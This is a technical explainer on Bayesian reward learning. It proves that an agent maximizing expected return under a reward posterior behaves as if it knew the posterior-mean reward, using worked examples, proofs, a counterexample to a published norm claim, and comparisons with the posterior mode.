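# Why maximizing expected reward under a posterior over rewards means maximizing the posterior-mean reward

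## What does it mean to be uncertain about a reward function?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation an agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting over time, the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Textbook problems specify the reward function in advance, but in many practical problems nobody can write it down, and the agent has to infer it from what people do or choose. This evidence is rarely enough to identify a single reward function, so the agent ends up with a probability distribution over many candidates and still has to choose how to act.

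The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, possibly by tossing a coin. The expected return of π under R is the average, over everything that chance can do, of the discounted rewards that π collects:

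J(π; R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. The discount makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. A reward function may also depend on the agent's action, but this doesn't change the formula in any important way.

Driving shows why a reward function can be hard to write down. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They could list the considerations but had trouble weighing them, so they assumed a reward function that is linear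 in features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The vector φ(s) lists known facts about the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and the unknown vector w holds the weight of each.

With a linear reward, expected return takes a simple form. Put w·φ(s) in place of R(s) in the formula for J. The weights are the same at every step and in every possible course of events, so they come out in front of both the sum and the average:

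J(π; R) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the feature expectations of the policy π. These expectations depend on how the agent behaves and how the world responds, but not on the weights w. Once we have μ(π), we can compute the expected return of π for any w.

With finitely many states, any reward function over states is linear in some set of features, because each state can have its own feature that equals 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The weights are then the rewards of the states, and the feature expectations are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state under the policy. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) write expected return this way in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, as visit frequencies multiplied by rewards.

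*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a much smaller example than driving. A person needs office supplies, and a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1, so p paperclips and q staples bring a reward of θp + (1 − θ)q. She knows θ, but the robot does not. The features are the two counts, and the weights are θ and 1 − θ. Because the robot acts only once, the feature expectations of its options are (90, 0), (0, 90) and (50, 50).

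### From evidence to a reward posterior

In the original game, the person moves first while the robot watches. She is slower than the robot and can make only two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. At first, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely. Suppose it knows that she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, the robot can rule out every value from 1/3 upwards. The remaining values are still equally likely, so its new belief is uniform between 0 and 1/3.

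That is Bayes' rule in its plainest form. In general, for evidence D,

p(R | D) = p(D | R) · p(R) / p(D)

The left-hand side, p(R | D), is the reward posterior. The prior p(R) is the agent's distribution over reward functions before it sees the evidence D. The likelihood p(D | R) is the probability that a person with reward function R would have produced that evidence, and p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior sum to one. Most of the modelling is in specifying the likelihood, because it describes how people's behaviour depends on what they want.

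People make mistakes, and a likelihood that allowed none would let a single mistake permanently rule out the true reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, usually handles this by modelling the expert as only approximately rational. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the first Bayesian version. Let Q\*(s, a; R) be the expected return under R of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The expert chooses a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q\*(s, a; R)), so better actions are more likely but bad ones remain possible. The coefficient β sets the expert's reliability. She chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect choice as β grows. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps.

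To apply the rule to the office supplies example, suppose the robot considers only θ = 0.2 and θ = 1.0 possible, with equal probability. Suppose also that β = 1 and that the person considers only the reward from her own two items when choosing. Two staples give her a reward of 1.6 if θ = 0.2 and 0 if θ = 1.0, so she makes them with probability 54% if θ = 0.2 and 9% if θ = 1.0. If the robot sees her make two staples, its probability for θ = 0.2 rises from 50% to 86%. Making one of each item would be much weaker evidence. That pair gives a reward of 1 under either hypothesis, and she makes it with probability 30% if θ = 0.2 and 24% if θ = 1.0, so the robot's probability for θ = 0.2 would rise only to 55%.

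More demonstrations do not always resolve the ambiguity. Ramachandran and Amir describe a process with four states in which the expert keeps choosing an action that leads from one state back to itself with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The high reward may be in the first state, which she is trying to return to, or in one of the other two. At least three different reward functions explain her behaviour, which is why Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) write in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions can fit the behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, and that having only a limited number adds further uncertainty.

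The prior therefore keeps some of its influence, and it should reflect what the designer knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior peaked at zero when most states probably have negligible reward. The resulting posterior has no formula except in special cases. Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that becomes slow when the space has many dimensions. Bajgar and colleagues instead fit a tractable distribution to the optimal Q-values and deduce the rewards from those. This let them apply Bayesian reward inference to two Atari games with raw pixels as input.

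### Evidence from comparisons

Demonstrating a task can be difficult, and it is often easier to show a person two results and ask which is better. The usual likelihood for such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers x to y depends only on the difference in reward:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Zermelo published the model in 1928 in a study of chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and collects many justifications for the model, one of which is that odds should multiply. If a person prefers A to B at odds of two to one, and B to C at three to one, she should prefer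 A to C at six to one. Taking logarithms turns multiplying odds into adding reward differences, which leads to the formula above.

Bradley–Terry can also be derived from noise in people's judgments. Suppose that each time a person judges an option, she perceives its reward plus a random error, and she picks the option that looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly Bradley–Terry. Gaussian errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution's cumulative curve (the "probit") in place of the logistic. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), most methods that train language models on human preferences through a reward function use Bradley–Terry.

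Bayes' rule applies to comparisons just as it does to demonstrations. The robot that gives even odds to θ = 0.2 and θ = 1.0 could ask whether the person would rather have one paperclip or one staple. The paperclip's reward exceeds the staple's by 2θ − 1, which is −0.6 or 1, so she says "paperclip" with probability 35% or 73%. If she says it, the probability of θ = 1.0 rises to 67%. Each later answer updates the belief again. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) applies the same updates to comparisons between whole trajectories, starting from a uniform prior over the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a version for personalizing AI models in which the weights are positive and sum to one, as θ and 1 − θ do. That method also treats the reliability of the answers as unknown and averages over its possible values.

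A designer who already has a rough idea of the reward can express it with a Gaussian prior. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a work on robots that learn from comparisons, centres the prior on a reward function that engineers supply beforehand. The posterior is proportional to this prior multiplied by one Bradley–Terry factor for each answer. Each answer shifts probability towards reward functions under which it was likely, while the prior lowers the probability of those far from the engineers' version. The method then keeps only the posterior mode, the most probable reward function.

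A Gaussian process extends this to reward functions of no particular form. It is a probability distribution over whole functions under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer chooses a kernel, which measures the similarity between points. Points that are similar under the kernel tend to receive similar rewards, so an answer about one outcome also shifts the belief about similar outcomes. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, trace the use of this prior for preferences to Chu and Ghahramani in 2005. A Gaussian prior multiplied by logistic or probit factors is no longer Gaussian, so Chu and Ghahramani fitted a Gaussian around the posterior's peak, which is called the Laplace approximation. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*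 (2019) does the same for preferences between trajectories. Numerical ratings are easier to handle because, if the person scores states directly with Gaussian error, the posterior remains a Gaussian process and Lindner and colleagues can compute it exactly.

### Acting on the posterior

Decision theory calls the rule that scores outcomes a utility function, and it did not traditionally allow for uncertainty about it. *Utilities as Random Variables* broke with that habit by treating a person's utility for an outcome as a random quantity with a density of its own. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, took up the idea for software that makes decisions on a user's behalf: score each decision by its expected utility under every candidate utility function, and average those scores by the candidates' probabilities. For an agent with a reward posterior this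 becomes

choose π to maximize E[ J(π; R) ], with R drawn from p(R | D)

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the same objective for a policy learned from demonstrations.

The expression contains one average inside another. The inner average, J(π; R), holds the reward function fixed and averages over chance events, such as a slippery road or a jammed machine. The outer average is over the candidate reward functions and reflects the agent's ignorance, since the person has one true reward function that doesn't change when the agent's belief about it does. Boutilier (2003) therefore called the quantity "expected expected utility". An agent that ranks policies by this quantity alone is risk-neutral, so it ranks two policies with the same overall average equally, however much J(π; R) varies across the candidate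 reward functions.

Suppose the robot is back at its machine, will get no more evidence, and holds one of two beliefs. Under belief A, it is certain that θ = 0.6. Under belief B, it thinks θ is either 0.2 or 1.0, each with probability one half. Belief B might arise if two people share the robot and it cannot tell whose order it is filling. One of them values a staple four times as much as a paperclip, and the other places no value on staples. The reward for each option depends on the true θ as follows.

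| True θ | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 72 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 54 | 36 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |

The mean of θ is 0.6 under both beliefs, but the robot can read its reward from the middle row only under A. Under B, that row applies to neither person who might have placed the order, so 90 paperclips will bring either 18 or 90, 90 staples will bring either 72 or 0, and the mixed batch will bring 50 in either case. Should a robot that maximizes its posterior-expected return choose differently under B than under A?

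## Why does the uncertainty average out?

The robot should make 90 paperclips under both beliefs. Under belief B, averaging the table's first and last rows gives an expected reward of (18 + 90)/2 = 54 for 90 paperclips, (72 + 0)/2 = 36 for 90 staples, and 50 for the mixed batch. These match the rewards in the middle row, where θ = 0.6.

The numbers match because each option's reward is a straight-line function of θ. The average of such a function over any distribution equals its value at the distribution's mean, however widely the distribution spreads. Expected return has the same property in problems with thousands of states and any number of candidate reward functions. Let R̄ be the posterior-mean reward, which gives each state the average of the values that the candidates give it: R̄(s) = E[R(s)], with R drawn from the posterior. Then, for every policy π,

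E[ J(π; R) ] = J(π; R̄)

An agent that maximizes the left-hand side therefore behaves exactly like an agent that is certain the reward function is R̄.

### The proof

Suppose first that the reward is linear in features, so that J(π; R) = w·μ(π), and only the weights w are uncertain. Then

E[ J(π; R) ] = E[ w·μ(π) ]
= E[ w₁μ₁(π) + … + wₙμₙ(π) ]
= E[w₁]μ₁(π) + … + E[wₙ]μₙ(π)
= E[w]·μ(π)
= J(π; R̄)

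The second line is the product written out feature by feature. The third follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the feature expectations can move outside the average because they don't depend on w. The last line holds because R̄ is linear in the features, with weights E[w].

In the office example, the mean weights under belief B are 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the feature expectations (90, 0), (0, 90) and (50, 50) again gives 54, 36 and 50. The weights don't have to be independent for this calculation to be correct. Here they always sum to one, so either weight determines the other.

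With finitely many states, this already covers every reward function, since each state can have its own feature. For an infinite state space, the proof goes back to the definition of expected return. Write E_R for the average over the reward posterior and E_π for the average over the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on that the agent may pass through under π:

E_R[ J(π; R) ] = E_R[ E_π[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … ] ]
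= E_π[ E_R[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … ] ]
= E_π[ E_R[R(s₀)] + γE_R[R(s₁)] + … ]
= E_π[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … ]
= J(π; R̄)

The important step is exchanging the two averages in the second line. If there are only finitely many reward functions and courses of events, the double average is a probability-weighted sum over the cells of a table, and adding by rows or by columns gives the same total. In the infinite case, Fubini's theorem permits the exchange if the reward function and the course of events are independent and the discounted total has a finite average absolute value.

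*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves this general version for any distribution over bounded reward functions, provided that γ is below 1 or the task ends after a fixed number of steps. If every reward has absolute value at most Rmax, the discounted total has absolute value at most Rmax/(1 − γ), which is ten times Rmax when γ = 0.9. Requiring bounded rewards excludes Gaussian posteriors, which give some probability to arbitrarily large rewards, but the proof only needs the average absolute reward, E|R(s)|, to stay below some number M at every state. The average absolute value of the discounted total is then at most M/(1 − γ), so Fubini's theorem still applies.

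### Agreement on every policy

The two objectives are equal for each policy, so they rank all policies identically. If a designer allows only some policies, such as those that a small neural network can represent or those that keep a car below a certain speed, the best allowed policy under the posterior is still the best allowed policy for R̄. A policy that falls one unit short of the best on one objective also falls one unit short on the other.

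The agent has to average the reward functions before it looks for the best policy. Suppose the robot thinks θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The best option is 90 staples if θ is 0.2 and 90 paperclips if θ is 0.8. At the mean of θ, which is 0.5, each of those options brings 45 and the mixed batch brings 50. The robot should therefore choose the mixed batch, even though it isn't the best option under either hypothesis. For a fixed policy, expected return is linear in the reward function, but the expected return of the best policy is not, because a different policy may be best for each reward function.

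The same distinction settles what happens if the agent minimizes regret. The regret of a policy under R is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for R. Its average over the posterior is

E[ max over π′ of J(π′; R) ] − J(π; R̄)

The first term is the benchmark, the average return of an agent that knows the true reward function. It doesn't depend on π, so a policy that minimizes expected regret also maximizes expected return. Under belief B, the benchmark is (72 + 90)/2 = 81, and the expected regrets are 27 for 90 paperclips, 45 for 90 staples and 31 for the mixed batch. Under belief A, the benchmark is 54, and the expected regret for 90 paperclips is 0. The robot makes the same choice and expects the same reward under both beliefs, but only under B could it have done better by knowing θ.

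*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses this remaining regret to choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. In one example, the expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. In a fixed maze, she would always go to the same goal, and the learner would never find out about the other two. The learner therefore picks the maze in which the best policy for R̄ has the highest expected regret, watches her there, and updates its posterior. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. The paper uses the linearity of expected return to show that, within each maze, the best policy for R̄ minimizes expected regret.

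An approximate version of R̄ is often good enough. If a learned reward function is within δ of R̄ at every state, then any policy's expected return under the learned function is within δ/(1 − γ) of its expected return under R̄. Schwarzer and colleagues show that the best policy for the learned function therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under R̄ compared with the best policy for R̄. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

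A system can therefore act well under a posterior that it never computes. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a neural network on tasks with known rewards to predict the reward of a state from a person's behaviour. They minimized squared error, so the ideal prediction was the posterior mean. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at an unknown goal. The demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal that didn't move anything. Policies trained on the predicted rewards closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. The method failed when the training data left out regions that a policy might explore, because the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places and the policy could exploit these errors. The bound gives no guarantee in such cases because it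 requires accurate predictions everywhere.

### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the agent cares only about expected return, or about an objective that ranks policies the same way, such as expected regret. A small change to the objective can undo the result, even when its name stays the same. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) studies one-step decisions made from a fixed set of data. It uses "Bayesian regret" to mean a level that the regret does not exceed with high probability, for example 90%, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues use the term for the average. Under belief B, the regret of 90 paperclips is 54 or 0, that of 90 staples is 0 or 90, and that of the mixed batch is 22 or 40. Each value has a probability of one half, so a 90% guarantee has to cover the larger one. The mixed batch has the lowest guaranteed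 level, 40, so the robot should now make that. Under belief A, it should still make 90 paperclips.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions. Uncertainty about this does no harm if it is independent of the uncertainty about the reward, because the agent can average over each separately, but the two may be linked. Suppose the office of the person with θ = 1.0 has an older machine that makes 80 paperclips in the time the machine in the θ = 0.2 office makes 90, and the robot cannot tell which office it is in. Making paperclips now brings a reward of 18 or 80, an average of 49, which is less than the 50 from the mixed batch. A robot that multiplied the mean θ of 0.6 by the mean output of 85 would get 51 and wrongly choose paperclips. The difference of 2 comes from the negative covariance between the value of a paperclip and the number produced. With several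 features, the error is the sum of such covariances, one for each weight and its feature expectation.

The uncertainty averages out only if the agent gets no evidence about the reward while it is acting. If the robot could watch the person's reaction to the first ten paperclips and then switch to staples, the number of paperclips it made would depend on θ. The feature expectations would then vary with the weights, so they could not be factored out of the average as constants. The same is true if the agent sees the rewards it collects, as reinforcement learning agents usually do during training. An agent that only maximizes R̄ ignores the benefit of learning more about the reward.

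The candidate reward functions must also share a scale, so that one unit of reward means the same under each. Multiplying all of one candidate's rewards by ten leaves its best policies unchanged but gives its original rewards ten times the weight in R̄.

Finally, the posterior mean has to exist, and some priors don't guarantee that it does. Ramachandran and Amir suggest that a designer who doesn't want to specify a largest possible reward can try a flat prior, which gives equal density to every assignment of real numbers to the states. This prior's total probability is infinite, and under their model of the expert, demonstrations cannot make it finite. Adding the same constant to every state's reward raises the value of all the expert's actions equally, so her choice probabilities don't change. The posterior therefore stays flat along that direction and cannot be normalized. A bounded uniform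 prior or a Gaussian prior avoids the problem.

### Where the result comes from

Ramachandran and Amir included the result in their 2007 paper as Theorem 3, with a proof in matrix form. Let **R** be the vector of rewards of the states, **V** the vector of expected returns from each state under π, and T the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The return from a state is its own reward plus the discounted return from wherever the agent goes next, so

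**V** = **R** + γT**V**, and therefore **V** = (I − γT)⁻¹**R**

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γT + γ²T² + …, and each row lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state for an agent that starts in that row's state. These are the feature expectations from the proof above. Because **V** is a fixed matrix multiplied by **R**, averaging **V** over the posterior gives the same result as replacing **R** with its posterior mean. Any known reward function has a single policy that is best from every state, so the best policy for R̄ maximizes posterior-expected return from every starting state.

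Ramachandran and Amir valued the theorem because it replaced a difficult optimization with an ordinary one. The agent can average the sampled reward functions state by state and solve a single planning problem, instead of scoring every policy against each sampled function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Theorem 2 in their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a straightforward extension of this result. They divide the interaction into a learning phase, in which the person and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and learns nothing more about the reward. The theorem applies only to the deployment phase. For example, after the person makes two staples, the robot should act as though θ = 1/6, the mean of its uniform belief between 0 and 1/3. Making 90 staples is then worth 75, and its other two options are worth 15 and 50, so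 it makes the staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the mean θ. In the office example, this gives the same result as using the mean reward function because the reward is linear in θ. If a paperclip were worth θ² instead, the robot would have to use its average value under belief B, which is (0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.52, rather than the 0.36 it would get by putting the mean θ into the formula.

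Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Probabilities, weights, sums*, described the result without referring to policies or states. He considered an agent that has to maximize 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ and asked whether the halves are probabilities, which express doubt about which reward function is correct, or weights, which mean that both are correct and matter equally. He concluded that the difference has no effect on an agent that will never learn more about its reward function. In the office, a robot that cannot tell which of two people it is working for should act exactly like a robot that works for both and gives their interests equal weight. The two robots could act differently only if they received further evidence, which could shift the first robot's probabilities towards one person but would not change the second robot's weights.

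Two beliefs with the same mean are therefore interchangeable, even if they have no reward function in common. One of Armstrong's examples gives equal probability to 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁, which again average to 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for θ = 0.2 and θ = 1.0, the new candidates have θ = −0.2 and θ = 1.4. The first describes a person who dislikes paperclips, and the second a person who dislikes staples. Ninety paperclips are now worth −18 or 126, but the average is still 54, so the robot makes the same choice as before.

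### Does Theorem 3 hold for every norm?

Ramachandran and Amir stated Theorem 3 in a stronger form than the proof supports. They claim that the best policy for R̄ minimizes the expected p-norm of the loss vector for all p. This vector has one entry for each state, which is the policy's regret when the agent starts there. The p-norm is calculated by raising each loss to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root. It equals the sum of the losses when p = 1 and the length of the vector when p = 2, and it approaches the largest single loss as p grows.

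The claim is true for p = 1 because the expected sum of the losses is the sum of the expected losses, and the best policy for R̄ minimizes each expected loss. For larger p, the proof also extends the result from single states to the norm, but without justification. The norm then depends on whether losses at different states occur under the same reward function or under different ones, which the expected loss at each state does not determine.

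The following counterexample is new, not taken from a published correction. Two reward functions, world 1 and world 2, are equally likely, and the agent has a choice in two states. At state 1, option A loses 1 in world 1, and option B loses 1.1 in world 2. At state 2, option C loses 1 in world 2, and option D loses 1.1 in world 1. Each option loses nothing in the other world. Rewards belong to states in Ramachandran and Amir's setting, so each option leads to its own state, which carries the reward. The agent has no further choices there, so these extra states add no losses.

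The expected losses are 0.5 for A and C and 0.55 for B and D, so the best policy for R̄ chooses A and C. The table compares it with a policy that chooses A and D.

| Policy | Losses in world 1 | Losses in world 2 | Expected sum (p = 1) | Expected 2-norm | Expected largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | 1 and 1.1 | 0 and 0 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

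The best policy for R̄ does best only in the p = 1 column. Choosing A and D puts both losses in world 1, where the largest-loss measure counts only one of them, and leaves world 2 with none. With these numbers, choosing A and D does better once p exceeds about 1.08. Replacing 1.1 with a number closer to 1 moves the crossover closer to p = 1, so for every p above 1, some such number makes the claim fail.

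The error does not affect the result about expected return. An agent's starting state is either fixed or random with given probabilities, so its expected regret is a weighted sum of the losses at the possible starting states. The argument for p = 1 also works for weighted sums. Ramachandran and Amir used p = 1 to measure policy loss in their experiments on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Schwarzer and colleagues carried over only the part of the theorem about expected return. The correction matters to a designer who wants to limit the loss from the worst starting state, because the best policy for R̄ may not do this.

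## Which average is it, and how does it differ from the best guess?

The posterior-mean reward R̄ averages the values that the candidate reward functions give to each state. Reward functions usually have parameters, such as feature weights, goal coordinates or neural network weights, and a designer might average those instead. When the reward is linear in the parameters, both averages give the same function, because the mean of w·φ(s) is E[w]·φ(s). For other models they can differ, and the theorem holds only for the average of the functions.

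Suppose one action is worth θ², where θ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a second action is worth 0.5. The first action is worth 1 under both hypotheses, so its mean reward is 1 and the agent should take it. But the mean of θ is 0, and an agent that substitutes this mean into θ² will value the first action at 0 and choose the second. It then gets 0.5 less reward, whichever value θ has.

With a reward of θ², the error from using the mean parameter equals the variance of θ, because E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ). In the earlier example of a paperclip worth θ², this is the gap between 0.52 and 0.36. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, the mean parameter gives too low a value when the reward curves upwards as a function of the parameter, and too high when it curves downwards.

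The difference can be large when the unknown parameter is the position of a goal. Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 1 at its goal and 0 elsewhere, and the goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a shelf. R̄ is 0.5 at each end, so the arm should go to one of them. The mean position of the goal is the middle of the shelf, where the reward is certainly 0.

Schwarzer and colleagues tried this kind of average too. They trained a network, again with squared error, to predict the goal's coordinates from computer-generated demonstrations, and passed the prediction to a ready-made controller. On a task where the arm only had to reach the goal, this closed 97% of the initial distance on average, compared with 93% for policies trained on predicted rewards. Averaging the coordinates did little harm there, probably because the demonstrations left little doubt about the goal, and most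 reward functions are close to linear across a narrow posterior. Predicting coordinates also needed less training data. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a small error in the goal moves the arm slightly, while a small error in the reward can change the best policy completely.

### Neural networks and Gaussian processes

The output of a neural network is not linear in its connection strengths, or weights. For example, take the network R(s) = v·tanh(u·s), where the state s is a number and tanh is an S-shaped curve with tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The weights u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 give the same reward function, but averaging them gives u = v = 0, which makes the reward 0 in every state.

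An ensemble avoids this problem. The designer trains several networks, perhaps from different random starting points, and averages their outputs at each state. The average approximates R̄ if the networks resemble independent draws from the posterior and their rewards share a scale. Different starting points do not guarantee such draws, since networks trained on the same data may all make the same error.

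Weight averaging merges the networks into one by averaging their weights. The agent then runs only one network, but that network outputs the reward at the mean weights. This is close to the average of the networks' outputs only if the outputs are nearly linear in the weights across the region where the networks lie. The two are equal when the networks differ only in a final linear layer.

The posterior mean function of a Gaussian process is R̄. With the usual kernels, this function returns to the prior mean far from the data. The prior mean therefore determines how attractive unfamiliar states look to the agent.

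With comparisons, the Laplace approximation introduces a further difference because it fits a Gaussian centered on the posterior mode instead of the posterior mean. Suppose the prior for R(x) − R(y) is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and a person says once that she prefers x. Under Bradley–Terry, the posterior peaks at 1.56, but its mean is 2.07. Her answer makes large negative differences improbable and leaves a long tail on the positive side, so the mean is higher than the peak.

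### The mean and the most probable reward function

Acting on the posterior's mode can lead to a different choice than acting on its mean. Suppose an action has reward +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, and doing nothing has reward 0. An agent that acts on the most probable reward function takes the action, because its reward under that function is +1. The mean reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so an agent that maximizes R̄ does nothing. It would take the action only if the probability of −100 were below 1/101, or about 1%.

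An agent that maximizes R̄ therefore takes its uncertainty into account. Each candidate affects the mean in proportion to its probability and the size of its rewards, so an improbable catastrophe can outweigh a probable small gain. The agent ignores only differences between beliefs that leave the mean unchanged, so it would treat the action above exactly like one it knew to be worth −9.1.

Maximizing R̄ doesn't always make an agent cautious, however. With the signs reversed, the action has reward −1 with probability 0.9 and +100 with probability 0.1, so its mean reward is +9.1. The agent now takes the action even though it will probably do harm, while an agent that used the mode would decline it.

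The mean and the mode can also lead to different choices when beliefs are less extreme. Suppose the office robot gives θ = 0.2 a probability of 60% and θ = 1.0 a probability of 40%. The mode is θ = 0.2, and the best choice at that value is 90 staples. They are worth 72 if θ = 0.2 and nothing if θ = 1.0, or 43.2 on average. The mean of θ is 0.52, at which 90 paperclips are worth 46.8 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot should make the mixed batch.

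Ramachandran and Amir also compared these estimates for a different task, estimating the reward function itself. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, and the median has the smallest expected absolute error. They considered the mode less representative because the posterior in inverse reinforcement learning typically has several peaks. For choosing actions, the median has the same weakness as the mode, because it is also +1 in the catastrophe example.

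When the candidates form a continuum, the mode also depends on which variable the designer uses to describe them. Suppose the reward θ of some action is positive, and the posterior for log θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of log θ peaks at 0, which corresponds to θ = 1, but the density of θ peaks at 0.37 because the change of variable stretches some regions and compresses others. The mean of θ is 1.65 whichever variable the designer uses.

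### The case for the mode

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the mode is nevertheless the better choice. The posterior mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, so the best policy for the mean may contradict what the expert did. The mode depends on a single reward function, so it avoids this averaging. They also showed that five earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning amount to finding a posterior mode, each with its own prior and likelihood.

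Their example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner observes the expert's action in every state and is given the three middle rewards and the range of the other two, which is 0 to 1. The best policy for the posterior mode is the same as the expert's, but the best policy for the posterior mean chooses the return action in the first state, so an agent there never leaves.

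This is a large error if the true rewards are as stated. Assuming that the agent stays put when it tries to move past an end of the chain, the expert's policy earns 2.14 from the first state, while staying there forever earns 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because the best policy for R̄ has the highest return on average over the posterior, and Choi and Kim evaluated that policy at one particular reward function.

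Their prior also favoured the mode. They gave the first and last rewards Gaussian priors centred on the true values, 0.1 and 1, with a variance of 1, and restricted both to the range from 0 to 1. The restricted priors still peak at the true values, but their means are 0.47 and 0.54. Under the same assumption about the ends of the chain, moving right from the first state is best only if the first state's reward is less than about 26% of the last state's. The prior mode is thus the correct answer, while the prior mean is far outside the region where the expert's policy is best. The mode still gave the expert's policy under a uniform prior, where it is the set of rewards that makes her actions most probable.

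The other source of the disagreement is the model of the expert. She always acted optimally, but the likelihood from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning allows for mistakes, so reward functions that contradict her behaviour keep some probability. If the learner knew that her whole policy was optimal, it would rule those functions out. Her policy would then have the highest return under every remaining candidate, and therefore the highest average return, so it would also be optimal for R̄.

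Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proved in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this agreement also holds for an expert who makes mistakes, if the learner models her behaviour correctly and knows exactly how often she takes each action. Her action frequencies then determine the differences between the optimal Q-values in each state, so all remaining candidate rewards agree on the best actions. Their mean does too, so its best policy in the original environment is optimal for her true reward function. The conflict that worried Choi and Kim can therefore arise when the data are limited or the model is wrong, but it disappears in the limit of many demonstrations under a correct model.

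Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on larger grids, with ten short demonstrations per training set. The table shows the average return that each learned policy lost relative to the expert's, measured with the true reward function. The true weights were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian prior was correct.

| Grid and number of features | Mean, uniform prior | Mode, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | Mode, Gaussian prior |
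|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 features | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 features | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 features | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 features | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

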